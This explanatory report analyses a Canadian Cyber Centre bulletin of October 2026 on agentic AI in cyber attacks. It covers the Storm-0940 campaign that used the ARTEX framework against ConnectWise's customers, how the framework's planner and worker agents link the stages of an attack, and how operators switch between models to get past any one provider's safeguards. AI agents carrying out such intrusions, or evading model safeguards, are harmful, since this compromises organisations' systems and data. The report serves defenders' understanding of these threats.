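# The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's October 2026 warning on agentic AI and cyber attacks

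## What the Cyber Centre warned of in October 2026

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) is Canada's technical authority on cyber security and advises governments, companies and the public on protecting computers and networks. It is part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. On Sunday 25 October 2026, the Cyber Centre published a warning about agentic AI as its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), under the heading "Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks". Agentic AI systems, usually built on large language models, plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. The warning followed news of a campaign in which Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a China state-aligned group, used AI agents for much of the work of breaking into organisations' cloud systems.

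The Cyber Centre argues that software can now link stages of an attack that people used to work through one at a time, so defenders have less time to notice an intruder and stop the attack. It maintains that the familiar precautions still work, but that gaps in them and slow decisions now do more harm than they used to.

### Powers to advise and powers to compel

The Cyber Centre gets its authority from its parent agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). Under the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019), CSE answers to the Minister of National Defence, unless the cabinet designates another minister. Its mandate has five parts: foreign intelligence, cyber security, defensive cyber operations, active cyber operations against foreign targets, and technical help to federal police, security agencies and the military. The Cyber Centre's work falls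 under the cyber security part, in which CSE provides "advice, guidance and services" to help protect the systems of federal institutions and any others that the minister designates as important to the government. CSE may not direct its own activities at Canadians or at anyone in Canada, with a few exceptions, such as finding and isolating malicious software on a network.

Advice is not an order. A hospital or a retailer that ignores the bulletin does not, by that alone, break the law.

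The power to compel is recent and lies mostly with the federal cabinet. Bill C-8, An Act Respecting Cyber Security, received royal assent on 16 June 2026, and its changes to the Telecommunications Act took effect that day (Government of Canada, 2026). According to the government's summary of the bill, the Governor in Council (in practice the cabinet) and the Minister of Industry can now direct telecommunications providers to do, or stop doing, whatever the security of the system requires, with financial penalties for those who disobey.

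The same bill created the Government of Canada's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026), which covers designated operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport. It lets the cabinet direct an operator to take specific measures within a set period, after weighing the effects on operations, public safety, privacy, cost and the delivery of vital services. The operator may disclose a direction only as far as necessary to comply with it. Operators must also report cyber security incidents to CSE, with a copy to their regulator, within a period that regulations will set at no more than 72 hours. The government is phasing the Act in, and the provisions on directions and incident reports were not yet in force on 17 June 2026. Once they are, CSE will receive reports and give advice, while the cabinet issues directions and the regulators check compliance.

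A threat bulletin is advisory, and the Cyber Centre publishes it among its guidance. In a few pages, the Cyber Centre describes a threat, assesses where it is heading and recommends what to do. Its bulletins carry weight because CSE has access to information that few private organisations can match. In its main public forecast, the *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, the Cyber Centre says it draws on classified and open reporting, CSE's experience defending federal networks, and CSE's foreign intelligence work. However, readers often cannot check the evidence behind a judgement, because CSE protects its sources.

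### Terms the warning depends on

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in reply to text, such as an answer, a plan or computer code. On its own it only writes. An agent is a language model with tools attached. The surrounding software runs what the model writes, feeds the result back to it, and lets it choose the next step, repeating this until it reaches a goal or stops without reaching it. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which the Cyber Centre released with agencies from four allied countries, describes agentic systems as ones whose agents reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention. The Cyber Centre's October bulletin uses the more cautious phrase "less human direction", which fits better with the role the Cyber Centre still sees for people.

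Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Testers use the same techniques as intruders, so a good testing tool is also useful to intruders. ARTEX, the software used in the Storm-0940 campaign, is an agentic penetration testing framework that its developer released in July 2026. A framework here is software that the agents run in and that can be reused from one target to the next.

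In cloud services, a tenant is one organisation's separate environment within a shared service such as Microsoft 365, with its own mailboxes, files, user accounts and settings. One weak supplier can give attackers a way into many tenants. Legal 500, a publisher of law-firm guides, relays an FBI account of attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants after a compromise affecting customers of a single backup service (*FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"*, 2026).

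People sign in to a tenant with a password and, ideally, a second proof of who they are. A program, such as one that backs up every mailbox at night, signs in with an application credential, a secret or certificate that belongs to the program rather than to a person. Anyone who steals the credential can do whatever the program could do.

Privileged access means rights to change settings, permissions or other accounts. An intruder who starts with access to one clerk's mail can use privileged access to create accounts, let an application read everyone's mail, or lock out the people trying to respond. The only figure for speed in the Cyber Centre's bulletin is the time attackers took to gain privileged access.

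### Reported facts

In the bulletin, the Cyber Centre reports what has happened, assesses what it means or what will follow, and gives advice. It does not label every sentence as one of these, so readers sometimes have to work out which is which.

The central report is that Storm-0940 used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations and, in some cases, went from selecting a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. A month later, the Cyber Centre made clear in its advisory *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) that the attribution to Storm-0940 is Microsoft's. The account therefore comes from one company, though a government agency with its own sources found it credible enough to repeat.

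The framework helped to identify targets, try passwords and explore the systems it got into. The Cyber Centre says that none of these techniques is new, but that the ability to link them, automate them and repeat them across many targets is. When people run an attack by hand, somebody has to read the result of each stage before starting the next. One person finds a password that works, signs in, looks around, and decides which account to go after next, perhaps the following morning. These pauses give an analyst time to spot an odd sign-in and close the account before the intruder has done much with it. Software that passes the result of one stage straight into the next removes the pauses, and it can do so at many organisations at once.

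The Cyber Centre states that attacks do not yet run entirely by themselves and that people still pick the targets, decide what the attack is for and supervise it, while machines do more of the work in between. It presents this as a description of the present, with no probability attached, and repeated it almost word for word in November. Summaries can easily omit the human role. For example, "AI agents attacked hundreds of organisations" leaves out the group that picked those organisations.

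The Cyber Centre also reports that, for now, much of this activity is widespread and noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to detect. Noisy activity leaves many traces, such as failed sign-ins at many accounts or rapid probing of one server after another. This reassurance does not cover all of the activity, nor does it extend to less sophisticated defenders, such as a small firm where nobody reads the logs. Investigators can also describe only the activity that somebody noticed, which will tend to be the noisy part, and the Cyber Centre does not discuss this limitation.

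### Assessments, and how sure "likely" is

The bulletin's boldest claim is an interpretation that the most important development is the appearance of a reusable framework that can help conduct operations on an industrial scale. The Cyber Centre considers this more important than the identity of any one group or the details of any one campaign. The logic is sound, though the evidence is limited. Disrupting Storm-0940 would remove most of the danger if the capability lay in its members' skill, but if it lies in software, other groups can adopt it, including some that could never have written it. The bulletin names only one group that had done so, and the wider claim is about what a range of attackers *can* do. The November advisory supports that claim on one point, reporting that users had copied ARTEX more than 12,000 times by the time its developer closed the source code on 8 October.

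Only one sentence in the bulletin's account of the threat carries the formal marker "we assess". In it the Cyber Centre predicts that, as the technology improves, attacks that use AI will "likely" be aimed more narrowly and leave less for defenders to notice. The word has a published meaning. In its threat assessment of October 2024 the Cyber Centre explained that "we assess" and "we judge" introduce an analytic assessment, and it matched its terms of probability to percentages:

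| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 9% |
| Very unlikely, very improbable | 10 to 24% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 25 to 39% |
| Roughly even chance | 40 to 59% |
| Likely, probably | 60 to 74% |
| Very likely, very probable | 75 to 89% |
| Almost certainly | 90 to 99% |

The Cyber Centre bases the percentages on logic, available information, earlier judgements and methods meant to make estimates more accurate, not on statistical analysis. It published the scale for a different document, but the bulletin uses the same terms, and there is little reason to read them differently.

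On that reading, the Cyber Centre sees a 25 to 40 per cent chance that its forecast of quieter attacks is wrong. It is much more confident that AI already helps attackers. In November 2026, it recalled its 2024 judgement that AI is "almost certainly" lowering the barriers to malicious activity and improving the quality, scale and precision of that activity.

The forecast is also hard to check because it has no date, only the condition that the technology improves, and it combines changes that could happen separately. For example, a group might target fewer organisations but still be easy to detect at each one.

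Other warnings in the bulletin use the word "may", which is not on the scale. Organisations may face attacks that move across several systems at once, and may soon have to make decisions within minutes that they used to have time to discuss. The Cyber Centre is especially concerned about critical infrastructure, where an incident at a cloud provider, a supplier or an identity system can spread beyond the organisation first attacked. It is also especially concerned about operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. It is reasonable to plan for these possibilities, but a board paper that quotes them as predictions overstates what the Cyber Centre said.

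### The advice: eight measures

The Cyber Centre's advice starts from the claim that agentic AI makes established security practices more important and not obsolete. It cites no trial or comparison in support. What it offers is an argument from how intruders get in. Weakly protected accounts, excessive access, exposed systems, unpatched software and gaps in monitoring remain the common routes. An agent finds these openings faster than a person does, but it needs them just as much, so closing one stops both. Cyber Centre staff list eight things that organisations should do:

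1. Require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, that a fake website cannot capture and reuse) for administrators, remote access and other important accounts.
2. Limit what users, applications and service accounts can reach.
3. Review the access that third-party and shared cloud applications hold.
4. Patch internet-facing systems promptly and remove services that nobody needs.
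5. Keep security logs, and watch for unusual sign-ins, new credentials and unexpected changes in access.
6. Decide in advance who can isolate an account, an application, a network or a service.
7. Practise for incidents that unfold in hours, not days.
8. Separate important systems from one another, and maintain tested backups that are offline or otherwise protected.

The argument from common routes supports some of these measures better than others. Strong sign-in, narrow permissions and patched servers work even when nobody is at a desk, but monitoring and response depend on people, who may be too slow to stop a three-hour attack. This is presumably why the Cyber Centre asks organisations to decide in advance who can shut off systems or accounts. A security team that has to find an executive at two in the morning before it can disable an account may lose most of the time it had to respond.

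The list contains no deadlines or thresholds, such as how many days "promptly" allows, how long to keep logs, or how often to rehearse. An organisation that wants to show it has acted on the bulletin must therefore choose and justify its own numbers, and anyone judging it should ask for those numbers first.

The Cyber Centre also tells operators of critical infrastructure that prevention alone is not enough and that they must prepare for important systems, suppliers or communications to become unavailable or untrustworthy. It refers them to its *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation (CIREN) initiative*, which it launched on 17 April 2026. *Cyber Centre launches new initiative to help Canada's critical infrastructure prepare* (2026) describes the initiative's purpose as helping organisations maintain essential services through the worst cases, including widespread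 and prolonged disruption.

### What was new

The Cyber Centre had been warning about AI for two years. Its October 2024 threat assessment listed five trends that would shape cyber threats to Canada until 2026, and the first was that AI was amplifying those threats. In January 2026 it warned that criminals were using AI in ransomware attacks, in which they lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. CFJC Today (2026), a news outlet in Kamloops, British Columbia, reported that AI tools were making victims easier to target.

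In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint statement to business leaders on what they called the AI shift in cyber risk. They expected the most advanced models to transform cyber attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They asked leaders to reduce the number of exposed systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls, and prepare for incidents.

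On 24 June the Cyber Centre (2026) followed with a statement warning Canadian organisations that AI could cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours in some cases. It added that attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses and combine them, a technique called vulnerability chaining. Two more warnings came in September. One was about attackers who used AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet. The other, on 29 September, was about suspicious activity against public websites, including federal ones, that may have involved AI agents.

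The speed of attacks and AI's part in them were already known before October. The bulletin went further by tying the warning to a named campaign and a named tool, and by focusing on how the tasks in an attack are linked rather than on particular tasks. Vulnerability chaining combines flaws to gain access, while the framework described in the bulletin also helps choose where to break in and continues the attack after gaining access.

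The advice also changed, though less. Both the June statement and the October bulletin call for prompt patching, less exposure to the internet, phishing-resistant sign-in, logging, separation of systems and rehearsed response. In October the Cyber Centre added limits on what applications and service accounts can reach, a review of third-party cloud applications, deciding who can isolate what, and protected backups. It left out the June advice on dealing with unsupported or legacy systems and on guiding staff to use AI tools responsibly. An organisation that works only from the October list could overlook an old server that no longer receives patches.

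### What the bulletin leaves out

The Cyber Centre gives no figure for Canadian victims and does not break down the "hundreds of organizations" by country. Its case for warning Canadians is that a reusable tool can be used against anyone. Evidence of Canadian targeting came only with the November advisory, where the Cyber Centre also cautioned that being a target is not a sign of compromise.

The eight measures also include no advice to use AI for defence, which is odd given the June documents. The Five Eyes agencies had devoted a section of their statement to it, urging defenders to match the speed of adversaries who already use AI. The Cyber Centre's own June statement had told leaders to consider AI for finding exposed systems earlier, testing controls and responding faster. The Cyber Centre has also joined Australia, New Zealand and Britain in separate guidance on the subject, listed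 as *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*. Global News reported in June that the federal government was itself using Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to test the security of government and critical systems, shortly before Washington directed Anthropic to withhold it from foreign nationals.

The Cyber Centre does not explain the omission. It may have wanted a list that every organisation could act on, regardless of its budget or which AI models it can access. An organisation can carry out all eight measures without buying any AI products.

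## The Storm-0940 attacks behind the warning

The campaign the Cyber Centre cited became public on 21 October 2026, four days before the bulletin, in Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). In a supply chain compromise, an attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers. The supplier here was ConnectWise, an American software company whose backup service had standing access to its customers' Microsoft 365 tenants.

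Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes the group as active since at least 2021 and as breaking in by guessing passwords or exploiting services at the edge of a network. Its use of the ARTEX framework was new. Microsoft said the group had used it since as early as September, according to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026). The targets included chemical firms, carmakers, law firms, governments and think tanks. Most of the attempts failed, but Microsoft said the group quickly gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations", according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*.

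The best-documented events took place over six days in October, and news reports have often treated them as one event. From 10 to 14 October, the group tried to guess people's passwords but failed. On 15 October, it used application credentials stolen from ConnectWise to gain access to hundreds of tenants.

### Password spraying, 10 to 14 October

Password spraying means trying passwords across many accounts in the hope that some will work. Attackers usually try only a few on each account, because most services lock an account after several wrong guesses. Storm-0940, however, targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). That is an average of more than 460 per account.

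*China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, published by Tom's Hardware, gives the fullest breakdown. More than 111,000 of the failures came on 11 October, when the rate peaked at 2,900 a minute, and 48 accounts each recorded over 1,000 failures. Almost 98 per cent of the activity ran into locked accounts.

The peak cannot have lasted long, since at 2,900 attempts a minute the group would have reached the whole day's total in 38 minutes. Guessing faster gained the group little because it mainly locked the accounts sooner. A locked account normally refuses even the right password, so at most about 3,000 of the attempts, or nine per account, can have tested a password.

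Microsoft saw no successful sign-in from the spraying. International Business Times UK reported that Microsoft also saw no access tokens (the temporary passes a service issues after a sign-in), no requests for data and no changes to any organisation's directory.

Huntress, a security company that monitors small and medium-sized businesses, noticed similar activity on a smaller scale. On 13 and 14 October, somebody tried to guess passwords at four law firms, also without success, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). The attempts came from an internet address that Huntress saw again the next day.

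### Signing in as the backup service

ConnectWise sells mostly to managed service providers, the outside firms that run computer systems for smaller companies. More than 100,000 providers use its platform, and each may look after dozens or hundreds of clients. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup product, formerly SkyKick, keeps copies of clients' email, files and Teams chats. An administrator at each client approves broad permissions for the application once, through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. The application then has its own identity in the client's tenant and can read and write data there with nobody signed in.

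To access a tenant, the application presents its credential to Entra ID and names that tenant. If the tenant has approved the application, Entra ID issues a token with the permissions the administrator granted. The application then uses the token to fetch mail, files or directory information through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface for programs. The same credential works for every customer who has approved the application, so anyone who steals it can enter all of their tenants.

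This is why the intruders didn't need a user to sign in or an employee's password. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, "doesn't apply because this is an application sign-in", Justin Kohler of the security firm SpecterOps said in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*. A client that had given every employee a hardware key was as open to this attack as one that relied on passwords alone.

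Besides access to mail, the permissions included the right to read and change a tenant's directory (its register of users, groups and applications), according to Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies' secrets at risk*. An intruder with that right can copy data and also change who else has access.

Huntress recorded the main sweep on 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC. The attackers used the backup application's credential to sign in to one customer's tenant after another, a few seconds apart and in a fixed order, which Help Net Security says pointed to an automated script working through a list. Huntress later described "scripted tooling, steered by an operator" in *AI, Scripts, Operator*, and considered this consistent with Microsoft's account of AI agents. The sign-ins were recognisable as illegitimate because they came from a commercial hosting company, whereas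 the real application works from inside Microsoft's cloud.

The clearest case of what an intruder could do next had begun a few hours earlier, in a single tenant. The intruder used a ConnectWise application for managing Teams to give that application the global administrator role, the most powerful in a tenant. Within about five minutes, the intruder had added new credentials to two other trusted applications, a service provider's management tool and Huntress's own security product. The new credentials were valid until 2028 and would have kept working after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen one. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that Huntress found and removed the rogue credential. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Huntress saw the same procedure in two such tenants and called it "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate".

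In roughly 50 of the organisations that Huntress monitors, ConnectWise applications had also given themselves administrator roles, mostly for managing email. Huntress suspected ConnectWise's routine automation because the software signature on those events matched the company's own, but ConnectWise had not confirmed this. An administrator who found such a change would have had trouble telling whether ConnectWise or an intruder had made it.

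Microsoft, which can see far more tenants than Huntress, found follow-on activity in multiple customer environments. Kapko quotes the company as saying that the agents surveyed directories, changed application credentials to keep their access, and altered identities, groups and privileged roles.

Huntress also saw a separate wave of attempts on 16 tenants in policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. The attackers seem to have chosen these targets deliberately, but iTnews reported that the attempts failed because most of the tenants did not use ConnectWise, so there was no ConnectWise application to impersonate.

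ConnectWise began investigating suspicious activity on 15 October and published an advisory the next day. It cut off Cloud Backup's access at 05:00 UTC on 17 October and took two related services offline about eight hours later, according to ITPro. By then, almost 47 hours had passed since the start of the main sweep, which had taken less than two and a half hours. ConnectWise brought Cloud Backup back on 28 October (Kovar, 2026, *ConnectWise CTO*), so customers could not restore data through it for eleven days. Each customer also had to find and reverse any changes the intruders had already made inside its tenant, because shutting off the service did not undo them.

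The group may have targeted other suppliers besides ConnectWise. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), the cloud security company Wiz found ARTEX activity in October that overlapped with Storm-0940's and targeted login systems at several other software and IT vendors. The agent repeatedly looked for ways around authentication and tried to reach the vendors' customer data.

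### How many tenants, and how fast

The most quoted sentence in Microsoft's post combines two figures that probably describe different activities. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes it as saying that the group used ARTEX to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts per minute. But 2,900 per minute is also the peak rate of the password spraying, which hit eight organisations and did not involve ConnectWise's credentials. At that rate, one attempt at each of 2,250 tenants would take 47 seconds, while Huntress saw the sweep continue for more than two hours.

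Tom's Hardware reports a different rate for the application sign-ins, with more than 200 in under four minutes using four application credentials. That is just over 50 a minute, nearly 60 times slower than the spraying peak. If the load was divided evenly, each credential signed in about once every five seconds, which fits the spacing Huntress saw. Microsoft may have measured a second peak that happened to equal the first, but it more likely merged two measurements in its summary.

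An alert triggered by thousands of failed sign-ins a minute would have caught the spraying, which did no harm, but missed the sweep, in which a tenant might see only one or two successful sign-ins by an application it trusted.

The figure of 2,250 tenants has also changed meaning as others repeated it. In The Vanguard USA's quotation, the group was *attempting* to sign in. Kapko, writing the day the post appeared, quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" that many tenants. Microsoft edited its post about six hours after Kapko's article appeared, so it may have corrected the wording. Three weeks later, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) described a compromise that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants.

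"Attempted" is the safer word, since an attempt is much less than access. The FBI may have meant only that the stolen credentials could have opened those tenants, but even that is doubtful, because the credentials worked only where a customer had approved the application. The notice cites the same source for this claim as for the three-hour figure, which suggests that the FBI was repeating Microsoft's count rather than making its own.

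Huntress's counts are smaller, and they separate attempts from successes:

| Tenants | What the number covers | Counted by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Attempted sign-ins after the ConnectWise compromise | Microsoft | The Vanguard USA |
| Almost 1,000 | Sign-in activity from one of the attackers' addresses | Huntress | ITPro |
| More than 300 | Successful sign-ins, within the almost 1,000 | Huntress | ITPro |
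| 162 | Unauthorised sign-ins confirmed by 16 October | Huntress | ITPro |

On these figures, the intruders got into roughly three in ten of the tenants with activity. That share may not hold for Microsoft's total, where it would mean about 700 tenants, because Huntress and Microsoft were not counting the same thing. Huntress searched for a single address, and ConnectWise told its partners to look for two more. Huntress's customers are also mostly smaller businesses, which may not be typical of the whole list.

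A successful sign-in shows that the intruders obtained a token, but not that they used it to read anything or change any settings. Cybernews nevertheless reported that hackers had broken into more than 300 organisations and put their secrets at risk. The claim of a break-in is fair if entering a tenant counts as one, while the claim about secrets describes what could have happened.

Microsoft described a campaign against "hundreds of organizations", a phrase that the Cyber Centre repeated, but Microsoft also counted attempts at more than 2,250 tenants. An organisation can have several tenants, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Microsoft may have left tenants where the credential failed out of the "hundreds". The tenant figure is the better one to quote, as long as it is described as counting attempts.

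### What "less than three hours" measures

The three-hour figure ends when the group gained privileged access. It does not include the time an intruder then needs to copy data, and it does not show how long the victim took to notice. The starting point, which Microsoft calls initial targeting, is vague. It could mean the first scan of a server, the first attempted sign-in or the moment an operator added a name to a list, and each would give a different figure.

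Microsoft reported that the group needed less than three hours in "multiple instances", according to The Vanguard USA. The FBI wrote "some intrusions" and the Cyber Centre "some cases". Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) uses the word "often", but the published figures don't support it. They don't include the number of fast cases, the total number of cases or an average time, so three hours may be typical of the group's successful intrusions or may describe only the quickest few.

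The three-hour figure also covers the whole campaign, and it is unclear how many of the fast cases, if any, were ConnectWise customers. None of them came from the October password spraying, which gained no access. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) gives the three-hour figure right after the 151,000 failed sign-ins, so a reader could easily conclude that one led to the other.

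Three hours is therefore a reasonable figure for rehearsals, but a poor guide to how much time an organisation will have in a real attack. An intruder with a stolen application credential may start with most of the access it needs. In the tenant takeover Huntress watched, the intruder went from new administrator to hidden credentials in about five minutes.

### What ConnectWise and Microsoft could not say

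Nobody has publicly explained how the credentials were stolen. iTnews noted on 19 October that ConnectWise had not done so, and the question was still open after Microsoft published its findings. Other suppliers know what to check if somebody left the credentials in a public code repository, but they face a harder problem if the group broke into ConnectWise's own systems.

Kapko pointed out that Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised. ConnectWise could not give a number either, because it cannot see into its customers' tenants. Each customer has to check its own records to find out whether it was compromised, and a small firm that kept no logs for mid-October may never know.

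It is also unknown whether the attackers took any data. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in "does not necessarily indicate that customer data was accessed or exfiltrated" (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*). ConnectWise said that its backup archives remained encrypted and isolated, with no sign of compromise. However, the stolen credential gave access to the live mailboxes and files that ConnectWise had backed up, and ITPro noted that the company's findings did not cover those.

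### Attribution and denial

Microsoft links the password spraying to the ConnectWise sign-ins mainly through shared infrastructure. After taking over the application identities, the agents "continued to use the same IP range" (block of internet addresses) to enter customers' tenants, according to the post as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Huntress's observations support the link, because the sweep on 15 October came from the same address that someone had used against the four law firms on the previous two days.

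This is good evidence that one operator was behind both, though somebody else could have rented the same servers. To identify the operator, outsiders depend on Microsoft, which has followed Storm-0940 for years. Infosecurity Magazine says the group guesses passwords and keeps its access by adding credentials to existing applications, and both happened here. But many other intruders do the same, so the resemblance adds only a little evidence that it was Storm-0940.

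ConnectWise declined to discuss attribution on 19 October. Two days later it said that a China state-aligned group appeared to be responsible, based on the evidence available to it, "including threat intelligence shared by Microsoft", according to an update quoted by The Vanguard USA. The victim's agreement with Microsoft's attribution is not independent confirmation, because it relies partly on Microsoft's intelligence. Nor is Wiz's finding of an overlap with Storm-0940, which starts from Microsoft's identification of the group.

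A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegation. According to Singh, the spokesperson told Reuters that China "opposes and fights hacking activities in accordance with the law" and objects to "smears and attacks" made under the excuse of cyber security. Beijing regularly denies such accusations, and the statement did not address Microsoft's technical evidence.

Microsoft's term "state-aligned" could describe a government unit, a contractor or a group that serves the state's interests without orders, although the title of the post uses the more definite phrase "nation-state campaign". The distinction changes little for most defenders, because a criminal could have used the same credential just as effectively.

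### Whether Storm-0940 has other names

Security companies name groups independently, so one group can have several names. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft lists "no known industry aliases" for Storm-0940, but Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) gives two, CovertNetwork-1658 and ORB07.

The second account appears to confuse Storm-0940 with a network that supplied it with stolen passwords. In 2024 Microsoft used the name CovertNetwork-1658 for a network of compromised devices, also called xlogin and Quad7, that someone was using for password spraying. It assessed that multiple Chinese groups used the stolen passwords, and it had seen Storm-0940 do so. ORB07 looks like another label for a network, since ORB commonly stands for "operational relay box", a device that passes on an attacker's traffic. Searching for Storm-0940 under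 these names will also turn up other groups' activity.

The security company CrowdStrike uses the name Vapor Panda for a China-linked group that ran ARTEX against more than 200 organisations from 17 October and compromised about 140 of them. CrowdStrike says this campaign is separate from the one Microsoft attributed to Storm-0940, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The figure of 140 therefore doesn't show how many of ConnectWise's customers were compromised.

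Storm-0940 may get a new name, because Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number for groups that are still developing and later gives some of them a permanent name. Organisations should therefore file records of this campaign under the ConnectWise incident and its dates as well as the group's current name.

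## How an agentic attack framework works and what people still do

ARTEX has no AI model of its own and uses a third party's. Microsoft published a technical analysis of the framework on 25 November 2026, which the Japanese technology site @IT describes in detail. The FBI's 13 November notice describes the same design more briefly.

### From a goal to a report

A person starts an attack by typing, in ordinary language, which systems to target and what to achieve there. A model breaks that aim into objectives that the framework can check, such as finding out which software runs a company's website. "Learn about the company" would be useless as an objective because it has no clear end point.

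ARTEX's planner agent reviews the findings so far and issues short instructions, which Microsoft calls intents. Worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The framework comes with thirteen tools, and attackers often add others. Each worker writes its findings into a shared store, and every new entry prompts the planner to decide what to do next. The cycle repeats until ARTEX meets the objective or reaches a set limit. A reporter agent then writes up the weaknesses and the steps to reproduce them, as a security tester would for a client.

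*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes the store as two linked records. One maps the target's domains, servers and services, and the other lists each goal, step and weakness with the system it concerns. Language models retain nothing between requests, so without the store every worker would start without the others' findings. If one worker finds a password in a forgotten file, the planner can retrieve it from the store moments later and send another worker to try it elsewhere. The store lets ARTEX link the stages of an attack, the ability that worried the Cyber Centre.

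The FBI writes that the framework needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting" and calls the workers "super intelligence" agents, though they run on models anyone can rent or download, such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. An operator can connect almost any model, including one altered to remove its safeguards. When one provider's quota runs out, ARTEX automatically switches to another. Microsoft therefore warned that no single provider's safeguards limit ARTEX and no single company's records show all of its activity, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026).

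### An agent and a script at the same task

Suppose someone wants the opening hours of a city's 30 library branches in one table. A programmer writes a script that visits each branch's page and copies the text under the heading "Hours". If one branch has rebuilt its website and the old page is gone, the script either stops or leaves a blank and continues, depending on how the programmer wrote it. It does not look for the hours elsewhere, because the programmer did not include instructions for that.

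A system built like ARTEX starts from an objective, such as "hours for 30 branches, each with the page they came from". The worker on the twelfth branch reports that the page does not exist. The planner reads that report with everything else in the store and tells a worker to start from the branch's home page instead. The worker finds the hours under "Visit us", in a picture of a poster. If the next eight branches rebuilt their websites the same way, the planner can use the location saved in the store to send workers straight there.

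The agent can also put a wrong entry in the table where the script would have left a visible blank. For example, the poster might date from last summer but have the right branch and the right kind of numbers, so the worker will probably report success.

Agents are also slower and more expensive, because every decision needs a request to a model. For 30 pages that all work, the script is better, and a good agent would write one and run it. This makes agents and scripts hard to tell apart from outside. A long run of identical, evenly spaced requests shows that a script was running, but not whether a person or a model wrote and started it. A careful programmer can also give a script fallbacks for the failures she expects, so the difference shows only when something happens that nobody planned for.

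### What the ConnectWise records can show

The sweep through ConnectWise's customers suited a script because the intruders repeated the same action for every name on a list. Huntress's description of scripts steered by an operator is therefore compatible with its finding that the data were consistent with an AI agent. But the same traces would also fit a person who wrote the script without AI.

Huntress relies on records from its customers' tenants, which include sign-ins and settings changes but not the instructions someone typed. The records can therefore suggest that a human operator was involved, but not how often that person stepped in. Microsoft says ARTEX agents can work "with little needed human interaction", but that statement doesn't establish how closely anyone watched the tool in October.

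The failed password guessing is harder to explain as the work of an agent that reads its results. Almost all the attempts ran into locked accounts, and such an agent should have tried something else within minutes. More likely, an agent or a person started an ordinary guessing tool and left it running.

CrowdStrike was more definite about the human role in Vapor Panda's separate ARTEX campaign, in which an operator steered the agents at key decision points, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). At nine of the targets, CrowdStrike confirmed further activity after the break-in.

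### Inside the operators' consoles

The security company Check Point got a much closer look because the operators of ten ARTEX installations had carelessly left their entire databases open to the internet. Researchers could see which models the operators chose, what they asked for and what the agents then did, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026).

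One operator used two ARTEX consoles to attack ten grey-market services and obtain their certificates for signing iPhone apps. The operation ran from 14 to 29 October, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). During that time the operator did little more than ask for progress reports and which service was closest to being breached. The agents searched the systems they had broken into and collected more than 300 certificates with their passwords. They then tested whether each certificate was still valid, and three were usable.

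Check Point estimated that the models cost $700 to $1,500, based on DeepSeek's official prices for about 36 billion tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for. That is roughly $230 to $500 for each usable certificate, not counting servers or the operator's time. Infosecurity Magazine rounded the total down to "just a few hundred dollars".

Another operator named as targets 13 websites that trade in accounts for Chinese mobile games. In about five days, the agents found that some sites kept sensitive data in files open to anyone, and took more than 190,000 sets of login details for one game. As with the certificates, most were useless. About 3.3 per cent of a sample still worked, which suggests about 6,000 usable logins in total.

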